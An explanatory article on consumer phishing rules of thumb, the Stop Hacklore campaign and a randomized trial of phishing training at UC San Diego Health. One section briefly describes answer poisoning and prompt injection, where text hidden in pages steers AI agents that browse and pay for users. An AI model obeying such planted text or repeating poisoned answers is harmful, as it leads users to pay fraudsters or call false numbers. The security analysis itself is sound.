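# Rules of thumb for spotting online deception, and how they hold up when people rely on AI assistants

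## What safety rules of thumb assume, and what an AI assistant changes

Online fraud is the use of emails, text messages, websites, calls or social media accounts to trick people out of money, or something that leads to money, such as a password. Phishing is online fraud in which the fraudster sends a message posing as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank, an employer or a parcel company, to get a click, a password or a payment. The story in the message is called the lure. For example, an employee might get an email about a change to the holiday policy that appears to come from the personnel department. The link opens a copy of the company's login page, which sends whatever the employee types to the fraudster. The fraudster can then log in as that employee and write to colleagues from a genuine account.

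The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports surveyed 4,682 adults in March and April 2026 for its *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), and 91% had encountered a cyberattack or digital scam attempt. That figure includes unexpected spam from strangers (78%), which many people would hardly call an attack. The more relevant figure for phishing is the 77% who had received an email or text that tried to get them to click on a suspicious link or attachment. More than half had dealt with someone posing as an organisation such as their bank or the tax authority. Email was the most common starting point for the latest attempt, at 29%, though 21% could not say where it had begun. Only 17% had ever lost money, including 7% who got it back through their means of payment, and the median loss was $235.

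So most people get past most attempts. Governments, banks and employers try to improve the odds further by teaching the public short rules.

### What a rule of thumb does

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a short rule for deciding whether to trust something. It bases the decision on a cue, a visible feature such as a misspelling or an odd address. For example, one rule is to delete a message if the sender's address looks wrong. Such rules are appealing because people can apply them without expertise, like knowing how mail servers work.

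Rules of thumb make errors. A hit is a fraudulent message that a rule flags, and a false alarm is an honest message that it flags. The value of a warning depends on how often each occurs and on the base rate, which is the share of fraudulent messages among all the messages a person gets.

Take 1,000 messages, of which 10 are fraudulent, so that the base rate is 1%. Suppose a rule catches 80% of the fraudulent messages but also flags 10% of the honest ones. That gives 8 hits. It also gives 99 false alarms, because there are 990 honest messages. The person ends up with 107 warnings, of which 8 are right, or about 7%. In general, with base rate $b$, hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of warnings that are right is

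$$\frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

Catching more fraud barely helps here. A rule that caught all 10 fraudulent messages would still raise 99 false alarms, so only 9% of its warnings would be right. Reducing false alarms helps far more. A rule that caught 8 of the 10 but flagged 1% of honest messages instead of 10% would raise about 10 false alarms, and 45% of its warnings would be right.

The original rule does provide some evidence. A flagged message is more than seven times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, and only 2 of the 893 messages that pass are fraudulent. But roughly twelve warnings in thirteen are wrong. If a check takes two minutes, the 107 warnings take more than three and a half hours to check, for the sake of eight frauds that the person might have ignored anyway. The benefit is also hard to notice, because avoiding a fraud means that nothing happens, and someone who deletes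 a flagged message seldom finds out whether it was honest. The false alarms that do come to light, such as an unpaid invoice or an ignored email from a new manager, are embarrassing. Dropping such a rule is therefore fairly sensible, and more reminders seem unlikely to change that.

How informative a cue is depends on the ratio of $h$ to $f$, here 80 to 10. Fraudsters can change that ratio because they choose how their messages look. If they learn to avoid a cue, $h$ falls while $f$ stays the same. Once $h$ is down to 10%, the rule produces 1 hit for every 99 false alarms, the same as flagging messages at random.

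### Four common rules and what they take for granted

| Rule | Cue or check | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Check the sender | The name, address or number behind a message | People can see the real address, and an impostor cannot easily use or imitate it |
| Look for errors | Misspellings, clumsy grammar, a wrong logo | Fraudsters write worse than the organisations they impersonate |
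| Avoid downloads | An attachment, or a file that a page offers | Harm arrives as a file, and people notice the moment of downloading |
| Look up the official contact | A number or address that the person finds independently | The place where people look is out of the fraudster's reach |

The rule about errors is the weakest, because it depends on the fraudster being careless or writing in a foreign language, and a fraudster can find a better writer. Looking up the official contact is more reliable in principle. The person ignores everything the fraudster has supplied and goes to a source of their own choosing, so the rule fails only when the fraudster has got to that source as well, as happens when AI answers contain false phone numbers. All four rules also depend on people remembering them on a busy day, and a trial at UC San Diego Health tested whether training achieves this.

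The rules of thumb also assume, without saying so because it seems obvious, that people see the message and its source for themselves.

### How an assistant composes an answer

An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search feature that answers questions in its own words. Suppose someone who is waiting for a parcel from abroad asks one whether they owe a customs charge. Products differ in the details, but an assistant with access to the web goes through roughly these steps:

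1. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries, often in different words from the ones the person typed.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages: the customs authority's, perhaps, along with a courier's help page, a forum thread and a site that the person has never heard of.
3. The software collects text from some of these pages. Logos and layout mostly drop out at this point.
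4. A language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, takes in the question and the collected text together and generates a reply piece by piece.
5. The person gets a single reply, the AI answer, perhaps with links to some of the pages.

For some questions, the assistant answers from what the model learned in training instead of searching, so there may be no particular page that the answer came from.

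An AI assistant's answer can remove or hide the cues people use to spot deception. The web address, which was visible in the list of search results, now sits behind a small link or is missing. Spelling mistakes in a source disappear because the model writes its own sentences. An urgent demand to pay within 24 hours can become a calm remark that a charge may be due shortly. People also lose the comparison between sources. An odd result stands out in a list of ten, but a single reply has the same voice throughout, so a claim from a forum thread reads just like one from a customs authority.

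Links can restore some of this, but only for people who follow them. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that Google users who saw an AI summary in March 2025 were less likely to go on to other websites than users who did not.

Relying on an assistant also has benefits. It may pass over a crude fake that the person would have fallen for, and a small honest firm with clumsy English no longer sets off a false alarm. People already relied on summaries such as newspaper articles, which also merge many sources into one voice. But a newspaper has an editor who chose the sources and has to answer for them, while an assistant selects pages afresh for each question, in seconds, and usually without a person checking the selection. The remaining cue is the assistant's name, so people have to decide whether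 to trust the product instead of whether to trust each source.

### Writer, go-between, judge and agent

AI plays several roles in online fraud, and they affect the rules of thumb quite differently. People who discuss "AI scams" tend to conflate these roles.

A fraudster can use AI to write a deceptive message, while the recipient may use none. Experts quoted in CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*, from October 2026, said that AI makes it easier to run scams that would once have been expensive or laborious. AI most weakens the rule about errors, since a fraudster can now produce fluent prose with almost no effort. But the recipient can still see the message, look at the address it came from, and notice what it asks for.

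An AI assistant is a go-between when it relays material that other people wrote, for example by summarizing search results or an inbox. With web searches, a fraudster no longer has to contact the victim and can instead publish pages that assistants will pick up and repeat as fact, a technique called answer poisoning. Because the victim starts the conversation, they are much less wary than they might be of an unexpected message.

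Some people paste a suspicious message into an assistant and ask whether it is a scam. The base-rate arithmetic still applies, but people mostly ask about messages they already suspect, so a larger share is likely to be fraudulent. Suppose that 250 out of 1,000 such messages are fraudulent, and that the assistant catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, as in the earlier example. It then produces 200 hits and 75 false alarms, so 73% of its warnings are right, compared with 7% in the earlier example. However, 50 of the 725 messages it passes as safe are fraudulent, about 7%, and a person who was suspicious enough to ask now has a reason to stop worrying.

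An AI agent acts for the user, for example by browsing and paying. The user may not see the page or the seller until the money has gone. In that case, a fraudster only has to deceive the software, and can use methods that would never work on a person. One is prompt injection, where the assistant treats text hidden in a page or message as an instruction. Teaching users to spot warning signs does little against this, because no user is looking at the page.

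The same chatbot could write a phishing email for a fraudster, summarise it for the recipient and, if the recipient asks, assess whether it is genuine.

### How many people use assistants, and how far they trust them

ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the US company OpenAI, had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI later announced that it had passed 1 billion active users, as CTV News reported. By the end of September the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. Google's rival, the Gemini app, passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to its parent company Alphabet, up from 650 million a year earlier. (A monthly count includes people who drop in once, so the two totals are not directly comparable.)

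Many of these people use chatbots to look things up, the use that matters most for rules about sources. OpenAI reported in 2026 that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 42% of US adults said they use chatbots to search for information and 20% said they use them for medical advice.

Other people get AI answers without asking, because search engines put them above the ordinary results. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reported that 77% of US adults said in August 2026 that they saw these summaries at least sometimes. Another 9% were not sure how often they saw them. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them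 more, or both.

For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the most useful recent survey on trust in AI, AP-NORC questioned 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026. Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 41% were somewhat confident and 49% had little or no confidence. In 2024 those shares were 5%, 30% and 64%. The public is still wary, but the share with at least some confidence grew from about a third to half in two years, a change well outside the margin of error of about four points.

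Trust also varies with use. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, an international survey, found that a fifth of people trust answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trust the news in general. Press Gazette puts the British figure for chatbots at 6%. But among people who use AI for news, 44% trust what they get, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The survey doesn't show whether using AI increases trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. Many users also notice mistakes. In Haner (2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

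All of these are opinions about AI in general, and someone who tells a pollster that chatbots are unreliable may still act on a particular answer, especially when it is hard to check. Only 20% of the adults AP-NORC polled found it easy to verify whether AI information is accurate, and 42% found it difficult. When asked where they go first to find out whether news about the midterm elections is true, 37% of respondents in the same poll chose an internet search and 4% chose an AI chatbot. But AI summaries are now so common in search results that many people who search to check something will read an AI answer anyway.

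## Rules that security experts have asked people to drop

On 24 November 2025, about a hundred current and former corporate security chiefs and other security specialists published an open letter asking people to stop repeating six common pieces of security advice. Bob Lord, who organised it, used to run security at Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee, and later advised the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The campaign is called Stop Hacklore. "Hacklore" combines "hacking" and "folklore", and the campaign's *Retire outdated cybersecurity advice!* defines it as modern urban legends about digital safety.

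Hacklore's *An Open Letter* (2025) had more than 80 signatories at launch, according to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*, and now has 102. They include Heather Adkins of Google, Geoff Belknap of Microsoft, former CISA director Jen Easterly, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The letter is meant for everyday people and small businesses, and explicitly excludes people at high risk.

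| Advice | Why the signatories want to retire it |
|---|---|
| Avoid public Wi-Fi | Encryption protects traffic even on open networks, and large-scale compromises this way are very rare |
| Never scan QR codes | There is no evidence of widespread crime from scanning itself; the danger is the scam that may follow |
| Don't charge phones or other devices at public USB ports | The signatories know of no verified cases in which an everyday user suffered "juice jacking", an attack through a rigged charging port, and phones ask before they allow data transfer |
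| Turn off Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payment) | Attacks are extremely rare and typically need special hardware, physical closeness and a device without current updates |
| Regularly clear cookies (small files that websites store in the browser) | It does little for security, and modern tracking also uses other methods |
| Regularly change passwords | There is no evidence that it reduces crime, and it often leads to weaker and reused passwords |

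In place of these, the signatories recommend four habits:

- Keep important devices and apps updated, automatically if possible.
- Turn on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, or use passkeys. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device that works only on the site it was created for. Codes sent by text message are a last resort.
- Use long, random passphrases of at least 16 characters, and never the same one twice.
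- Let a password manager create, store and fill in passwords. It fills them in only on the genuine site.

The experts also ask organisations to build systems that survive an employee's mistake, and ask software makers to fix their products instead of expecting over a billion users to change their behaviour.

The signatories give reasons but no figures, and some have a stake in the replacements. They include executives of 1Password and Dashlane, which sell password managers, and the head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys. The claim of "no verified cases" is also weaker if cases are likely to go unnoticed, and someone whose photos leaked through a charging port might never find out. USB ports are still less of a worry because the phone prompts the user before sharing anything.

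Four of the six items are blanket bans, which are inaccurate as rules of thumb. A ban on public Wi-Fi flags every network without using any cue to tell dangerous ones from safe ones, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, and the share of its warnings that are right equals the base rate. If one connection in 100,000 were dangerous, the ban would be wrong 99,999 times out of 100,000. A blanket ban can still be sensible where the harm is grave and people give up little by abstaining, as with eating unidentified wild mushrooms. But a traveller who avoids every open network gives up quite a lot.

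### The padlock

The advice to look for a padlock in the browser's address bar is older than the Wi-Fi rule, and both dealt with eavesdropping. When most websites sent pages without encryption, someone in the same café could read what other customers typed, including their passwords. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and that the site had a valid certificate, a digital document showing that whoever runs the site controls the address in the bar.

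Then encryption became normal, which removed most of the reason to avoid public Wi-Fi. It also made the padlock misleading, because many people had come to read it as a sign of an honest site. The certificate behind it shows only who controls an address, so a fraudster who registers an address that resembles a bank's can get a certificate for it.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 login pages are fake, and that 90% of honest pages but only 10% of fakes have a padlock. Then 884 pages have a padlock and 2 of those are fake, or about 1 in 440. If padlocks later spread to 99% of honest pages and 95% of fakes, 989 pages have one and 19 of those are fake, or 1 in 52. The rate for all pages is 1 in 50, so the padlock would then be almost useless for spotting fakes.

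Public bodies have been slow to drop the advice to look for the padlock. Whittle-le-Woods Parish Council's *Fake QR Code Stickers*, an English notice about parking fraud, tells residents to check that a link is secure by looking for "https://" at the start, the prefix that goes with the padlock. Fake parking sites can have that prefix too. The notice cites losses of over £3.5 million in a year, the sum that the British authorities reported in 2025.

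### Forced password changes

Many employers used to make staff choose a new password every few months so that a thief who had secretly obtained the old one could not use it indefinitely. If an office requires a change every 90 days, a password stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average.

Changing passwords regularly helps only if a thief waits before using a stolen one. Someone who obtains a password through a fake login page can use it within minutes, then change the account's settings to stay in. People who must invent a new password every quarter also tend to make small changes, such as "Summer2026" to "Autumn2026", which a thief with the old password can guess. The signatories recommend making each password unique instead. This addresses a more common danger, that a breach at one site opens accounts at others. Changing a password still makes sense when there is reason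 to think that someone has it.

Official advice lags here too. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) updated its tips for international travellers on 25 November 2025, the day after the letter came out. It still told people to change the passwords on all their devices when they got home, and not to bank or shop over public Wi-Fi, as The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026) pointed out. The FCC had by then taken down its page on juice jacking. But the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, had warned about airport USB ports as recently as March 2025, as Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking* recounts. USA Today and Forbes were among the outlets that repeated the warning over the following Christmas.

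### Three ways a rule ages

These cases suggest that a rule of thumb can become outdated because the threat shrinks, because attackers gain the sign of safety it relies on, or because a product now does the check. The reason affects what should happen to the rule.

When a threat becomes rarer, more of the rule's warnings are false alarms. Bluetooth attacks on everyday users seem to be so rare that a rule against them mostly produces false alarms. Police or companies can also reduce a threat. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a March operation against the infrastructure of Tycoon2FA, a service that supplies criminals with ready-made phishing pages. Phishing linked to the service fell by 15% in March, 22% in April and 74% in May, to 1.5 million. But criminals can move to a rival service, so a rule dropped for this reason may have to come back.

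Attackers learn to display the cues people trust, as they did with the padlock. They have also become skilled at disguising web addresses, which makes the advice to hover over a link and read the address less reliable, according to *Why It's Time to Kill the Hacklore*, from the security company Huntress. This is the most dangerous way for a rule to become outdated, because people who trust the old cue may feel safer on a fake page than they would with no rule at all.

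Honest organisations can also make a cue unreliable. In *For Cybersecurity Awareness Month, how about better cybersecurity advice?*, Wisniewski (2022) counted at least 159 domains and subdomains that users of Microsoft's cloud services might legitimately encounter. Wisniewski, who works for the security company Sophos and later signed the letter, asked whether staff were supposed to memorise them. Fraudsters lower a rule's hit rate, while a company with this many addresses raises its false-alarm rate. Warnings about attachments have both problems, because the list of dangerous file types keeps changing as criminals switch formats, and Windows Explorer hides the file type by default.

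Some rules can be dropped because software now does the check, usually more reliably than people did. Browsers now encrypt traffic and warn about connections they cannot verify, which makes the Wi-Fi rule redundant. A password manager compares a site's address with the one it has stored, so it catches a swapped letter that a tired person might miss. Wisniewski wants employers to go further and have mail filters and security software inspect links and files, so that staff can concentrate on what criminals are trying to get them to do. But dropping a rule for this reason is safe only if the product does the check well. Low Entropy's post *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* agrees with the letter about charging phones, but notes that simpler USB gadgets can be vulnerable in ways that a phone is not.

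### Is it safe to scan QR codes?

The item about QR codes is the most contestable, because criminals do use QR codes. In Redondo Beach, California, fraudsters put counterfeit QR code stickers on about 150 parking meters, next to the labels of real payment apps, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. Drivers who scanned them reached a fake payment site. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Quishing’* (2025) traced a similar scheme in the English town of Leamington Spa to an operation that stretched to Dubai, Cyprus and the Philippines. Many victims of such schemes also end up with bogus subscriptions that charge them repeatedly.

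Britain's fraud reporting centre, Action Fraud, received more than 780 reports of QR-code fraud between April 2024 and April 2025, with losses of almost £3.5 million (Whittaker, 2025, *Major warning issued over car park QR code scams*). That is about £4,500 per report. People who lose only a few pounds may not bother to report it, so the average probably overstates the typical loss and the count probably understates the number of victims.

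QR codes also turn up in phishing emails. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that Microsoft detected 7.6 million such emails in January 2026 and 18.7 million in March, a rise of 146%. Even if every month had matched March, QR codes would have appeared in fewer than 1% of the 8.3 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected from January through March.

Lord responds by separating how a scam reaches someone from how it does harm. The sticker delivers a link, and opening a link in an up-to-date browser is very unlikely to damage a phone. The harm comes when the driver types in card details, and it would be the same if the link had come by text message. He adds that financial scams fall outside the project, which covers the security of accounts and devices.

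This is right about phones, but it does not help the driver much. Obeying "never scan QR codes" would have saved the driver's money. Someone who followed all four of the letter's recommendations could still have paid the fake site, because updates and strong passwords don't stop people from entering a card number. The rule needs a replacement, and Low Entropy offers a good one, which is to type in a site's address yourself before entering information there, especially when money is involved. That rule would protect people from the sticker, still let them scan a restaurant menu, and also cover links in emails and texts.

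### Are the old rules at least harmless?

Lord rejects another objection, that experts might as well leave a pointless precaution alone because it does no damage and a reversal would confuse people. Gadget Review, a product site, called juice jacking a hack that doesn't exist but still recommended simple precautions, on the grounds that they protect against "both real and imaginary USB threats". Lord made fun of this in the newsletter. In a podcast transcript that the privacy company DeleteMe published, he argued seriously that baseless advice is "not harmless", because people have very little attention to give to security.

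Someone who stops worrying about charging ports could plausibly go on to install a password manager, but the signatories do not show that this happens. The person may simply do less. A better argument is that bad rules point people at the wrong danger. The Hacklore Newsletter's *Hacklore, the Valentine’s Day Edition* (2026) attributes most account takeovers to phishing, impersonation, reused passwords and missing multi-factor authentication. A traveller who avoids the airport Wi-Fi can still lose an account by answering a text from a fake bank.

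For now, people are confused because they hear both the old rules and experts' requests to drop them. Some of the confusion comes from advice that is correct only for certain people. PC World turned a report by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, into tips for everybody, although the agency had written it for people such as senior officials, journalists and dissidents. A surveillance agency might well attack a dissident's phone over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but hardly anyone would go to that trouble for an ordinary holidaymaker.

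Low Entropy's main complaint is about privacy. Restaurants often use the same outside company for their QR-code menus, so that company can record where a customer eats, when, and how much they spend. The post also disputes that tracking is unstoppable, because browsers are getting better at resisting fingerprinting (recognising a device by its settings). But even this critic doesn't clear cookies, and opens QR codes in a private browsing window instead. Lord considers privacy, like financial scams, important but outside the project. That is a reasonable limit for a campaign, but a newspaper that prints "QR codes are fine" will probably not mention that limit.

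### What the letter leaves out about AI

The letter does not mention AI assistants. In January 2026, Lord wrote that a reader had suggested adding "newly minted AI hacklore" to the project, and he asked subscribers for their views.

Three of the four recommendations do not depend on how a person reads a message. A password manager will not fill in a password on a fake site, whether the link came from an email or a chatbot. Multi-factor authentication and updates work the same way whether or not someone uses an assistant. But none of these measures helps when a user calls a fraudster's phone number that an assistant gave them.

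## The UC San Diego Health trial of phishing training

Many people learn their rules of thumb at work, in an online security course they take every year. Insurers and regulators often require this training, the computer scientist Grant Ho said in the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*. Employers may also test staff by sending them harmless imitations of phishing messages, known as simulated phishing. Anyone who clicks on the link gets a short lesson on spotting such messages, which researchers call embedded training.

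Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested both methods on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. They presented their paper, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, in May 2025 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference.

The standard lesson page gave the familiar advice to look for spelling and grammar errors, notice an unusual tone, hover over links, and verify links through a reputable source. Other versions covered unusual senders, urgent language, and greetings without a name. The trial therefore tests whether teaching people these cues changes what they click on, not how well the cues identify phishing.

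### What the staff received

Between January and October 2023, the hospital's security team ran eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing. Each employee got one email per round, and the team used ten different emails in four different orders. The failure rate is the share of recipients who clicked on the link. The team set the mail filter to let the emails through, so these are failure rates for phishing that has already reached the inbox.

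The team randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people for the whole trial.

| Group | What appeared after a click |
|---|---|
| Untrained (the control group) | An ordinary "404" error page that did not mention phishing |
| Generic static | A page of tips on avoiding phishing |
| Generic interactive | A sample phishing email, with questions about its warning signs |
| Tailored static | The email that the person had just fallen for, with its warning signs highlighted |
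| Tailored interactive | Questions about the email that the person had just fallen for |

The failure rates varied enormously between lures. The table below gives them for the untrained group and for the four trained groups, averaged.

| What the email claimed | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Your Outlook account is suspended | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Hackers have stolen your password | 3.4% | 1.1% |
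| Enrolment for staff benefits is approaching | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Someone has shared a document with you | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| A doctor has shared a file with you | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| A document needs your signature | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| There is a new building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| You have a speeding fine to pay | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| There is a new dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| There is a new holiday and sick-leave policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

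The emails about accounts and passwords, which many people picture when they think of phishing, fooled hardly anyone. The dull announcements that claimed to be from the personnel department fooled the most people. This makes sense because a genuine email about a new holiday policy also goes to everybody, has an impersonal greeting and contains a link, so someone who distrusted the fake on those grounds would also raise a false alarm about the real one.

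### Why the trial needed an untrained group

If the hospital had trained everyone and sent the holiday email in January and the Outlook email in October, the failure rate would have dropped from about 31% to 2%, and the training would have looked very effective even if nobody had learned anything. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference, Dameff and Mirian (2025) write, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" With a control group, trained and untrained people get the same emails in the same months, so an easy lure lowers both groups' failure rates equally.

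Random assignment also deals with the problem that only people who click get the lesson. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied simulated phishing at a large US university, where 20% of the staff who clicked on one email also clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of the gap probably exists because some people click more than others to begin with, though a naive comparison would suggest that the lesson doubles the risk. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole groups, including everyone who never saw a lesson.

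The training industry mostly relies on figures without a control group. KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual course, responded to the trial through its employee Roger Grimes. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, he wrote that the share of people who click falls from more than 30% among new customers to under 5% with training. Training may have caused some of that drop, but there is no way to tell how much without comparing them with untrained staff at the same companies. Grimes also says that fewer than 3% of customers have ever had a data breach while with KnowBe4, compared with 4 in 10 companies in general each year, but companies that pay for training may well spend more on other defences too.

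Grimes, who acknowledges a bias, also objects that such studies never follow KnowBe4's recommendation to send a simulated phishing email at least once a month. The hospital came close, with eight rounds in ten months.

### The annual course

All full-time staff had to take the annual course, so the trial had no group without it. Ho and colleagues instead compared people by how long ago they had taken it. Employees join at different times of year, so in any given month some had just finished the course, others had finished it ten months earlier, and about 16% were overdue. If the course taught people something they gradually forgot, those who took it longer ago should fail more often.

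People who had taken the course more recently were not less likely to click. The odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every additional 30 days since the course, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Ho concluded in Cybersecurity Dive's *Why security awareness training doesn't work* (2025) that annual training gives people no meaningful new knowledge. The flat line could also mean that people learned something lasting the first time they took the course. Earlier research makes this less likely, because scores on security quizzes tend to fall back within months. Even then, only the first course would be worth taking. If the course takes half an hour, 19,789 people spend nearly 9,900 hours a year on it.

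### What "1.7%" means

Embedded training helped a little. Averaged over the ten lures, 13.76% of untrained people and 12.04% of trained people clicked, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. Dameff and Mirian gave this as "1.7%" in their talk. SC Media's *Black Hat* repeated the figure as an "average improvement rate", and UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* rounded it to a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking. Readers could easily take either description to mean that 100 clicks would become 98, which understates the effect.

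If 10% of untrained employees fall for a phishing email, 100 out of 1,000 will click. Training that lowers the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points would prevent 17 of those clicks, leaving 83.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect with a statistical model. The model leaves out the first month, when nobody had yet had a lesson, and adjusts for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and each person's earlier failures. It gives trained people 9.5% lower odds of clicking. The odds are the number who click divided by the number who don't, here 100 to 900. Multiplying by 0.905 and converting back to a share gives

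$$\frac{0.905 \times \frac{100}{900}}{1 + 0.905 \times \frac{100}{900}} \approx 0.091$$

So about 91 people click, and training prevents 9 clicks. Depending on the method, training prevents between 9 and 17 clicks per 1,000 people, and more than 80 still click.

A fraudster often needs only one employee's account, so preventing 9 clicks may be less worthwhile than it would be if each click did separate harm. In an office of 20 people who each have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. Lowering each person's chance to 8.3%, the more favourable estimate, reduces that to 82%.

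The effect is statistically significant, which means only that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A trial with this many emails can detect very small effects. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 14% lower odds, which suggests that the effect is small but not zero.

The results for individual lures are much less certain. Training seems to have cut clicks on the email about a stolen password by two thirds. But the trained groups did slightly worse on average than the untrained group on the email about a suspended Outlook account, which used almost the same pretext. Only about 4,900 people received the Outlook email, so each group's failure rate depends on roughly 15 to 24 clicks.

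Tailoring the lesson or making it interactive hardly mattered. Averaged over the lures, the four trained groups had failure rates of 12.2%, 11.9%, 12.0% and 12.1%. If the advice itself produced the benefit, one would expect the better lessons to show a clearer advantage. All four lessons also told people they had just fallen for a phishing test, and perhaps that brief message accounts for most of the benefit.

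The choice of lure affected clicks far more than training did. Untrained people were 20 percentage points more likely to click on the dress code email than on the shared document email, a difference about twelve times as large as the average effect of training.

### Why so few people learned anything

In a typical round, only the roughly 10% of employees who clicked could get a lesson. The others got none, on the assumption that someone who avoids one phishing email can avoid the next.

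In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked a phishing link, and by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then fell for the last one. Ariana Mirian, one of the researchers, said in KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025), "Each month, a new set of users is failing."

People differ somewhat in how easily they are fooled, but clicking was not confined to a careless few. Across the whole trial, recipients clicked on about 12.7% of the emails, and the average employee got about seven and a half of them. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 64% of employees would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was 56%, not far below that.

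This makes it hard to justify punishing people who fail. At Luminis Health, a hospital system in Maryland, the IT department notifies an employee's supervisor after three failed tests, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). In the San Diego trial, 9.8% of employees failed at least three times in eight months, so the same policy would have reported about 1,900 people. If the trial had sent only emails about Outlook accounts, the policy would have reported almost nobody. Mirian told the Black Hat audience that employers should stop punishing people for failing, because they would end up punishing half the company.

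The other problem is that the people who got a lesson mostly ignored it. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and more than 75% ended in less than a minute. Depending on the group, between 37% and 51% of sessions were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though some of these may reflect browsers that blocked the timing software. Employees reached the end and clicked a button to acknowledge the lesson in only 24% of sessions.

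Completion rates were 23% for first lessons and 24% for repeats, so people do not seem to have been quitting because they were tired of the same lesson. Ho attributes the low rates to employees seeing security as a secondary goal. Someone who opens an email about the dress code wants to learn about the dress code and get back to work. Volunteers in a laboratory have nothing else to do, and in one earlier experiment they spent 15 minutes on training.

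The trial compares whole groups, so it measures the effect of running such a programme, including the lessons that people skipped or never got. Of the roughly 15,800 employees in the trained groups, 9,049 saw at least one lesson and more than 40% saw none. The effect on someone who studies the lesson carefully could be larger.

### The people who finished the lesson

One result seems to show that careful study helps. Among employees in the interactive groups who received training, those who completed at least one lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than those who completed none.

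This comparison is not randomized, unlike the one with the untrained group, because employees chose whether to finish the lesson. People who answer every question on a security page may already read emails carefully. In that case, the 19% would reflect a difference between people rather than an effect of the lesson, and making everyone else complete it would achieve little.

Ho and colleagues offer some evidence that the lesson itself helped. If people who finished it did better only because they were more conscientious, those who completed the static lessons should have done better too. Instead, their odds of failing were about 6% higher than those of people who had not finished, a difference that was not statistically significant.

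This is a reasonable argument, but different kinds of employees may have finished the static and interactive lessons. Employees could complete a static lesson by clicking a button at the bottom of the page, but they had to answer every question to complete an interactive one. They finished 32.6% of the generic static lessons and only 15.6% of the generic interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive lessons may have been unusually diligent. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would extend to everybody.

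Each additional static lesson that a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing later. The lessons may do harm, perhaps by making people overconfident, but the association could also arise because only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons. The model adjusts for the number of earlier failures, but that may not fully capture how susceptible a person is. The interactive lessons did not show the same pattern, which is some evidence of a real difference between the two types.

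Even if the 19% were entirely due to the lesson, the gain would be modest. Among 1,000 employees with a failure rate of 10%, persuading everybody to complete an interactive lesson would prevent about 18 of the 100 expected clicks.

### What the trial cannot show

The trial covers one employer, and hospital staff are often in a hurry. Other workplaces may differ in how much email people get and how much of it comes from strangers. UC San Diego Health does not allow the researchers to share the raw data, so nobody outside the project can rerun the analysis.

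Even the untrained group had some training, because its members had to take the annual course like everyone else. They also knew that the hospital ran phishing tests, and seeing an error page after clicking a link about holidays may have made some of them suspicious. These factors would make the gap between the groups smaller than the gap between training and no training at all. The trial is therefore better evidence of what embedded lessons add to an annual course than of how people would fare without any warning.

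A click also doesn't always lead to a loss, because a person who opens a fake login page can still notice that something is wrong and close it. In a university study, Hydari and colleagues found that employees clicked on 12.47% of the simulated emails but, among the emails that tested for it, entered their login details in only 2.99% of cases. If training makes people more careful at that second step, a trial that counts only clicks would miss the effect. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reported on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports also measuring leaked passwords and reports to the security team.

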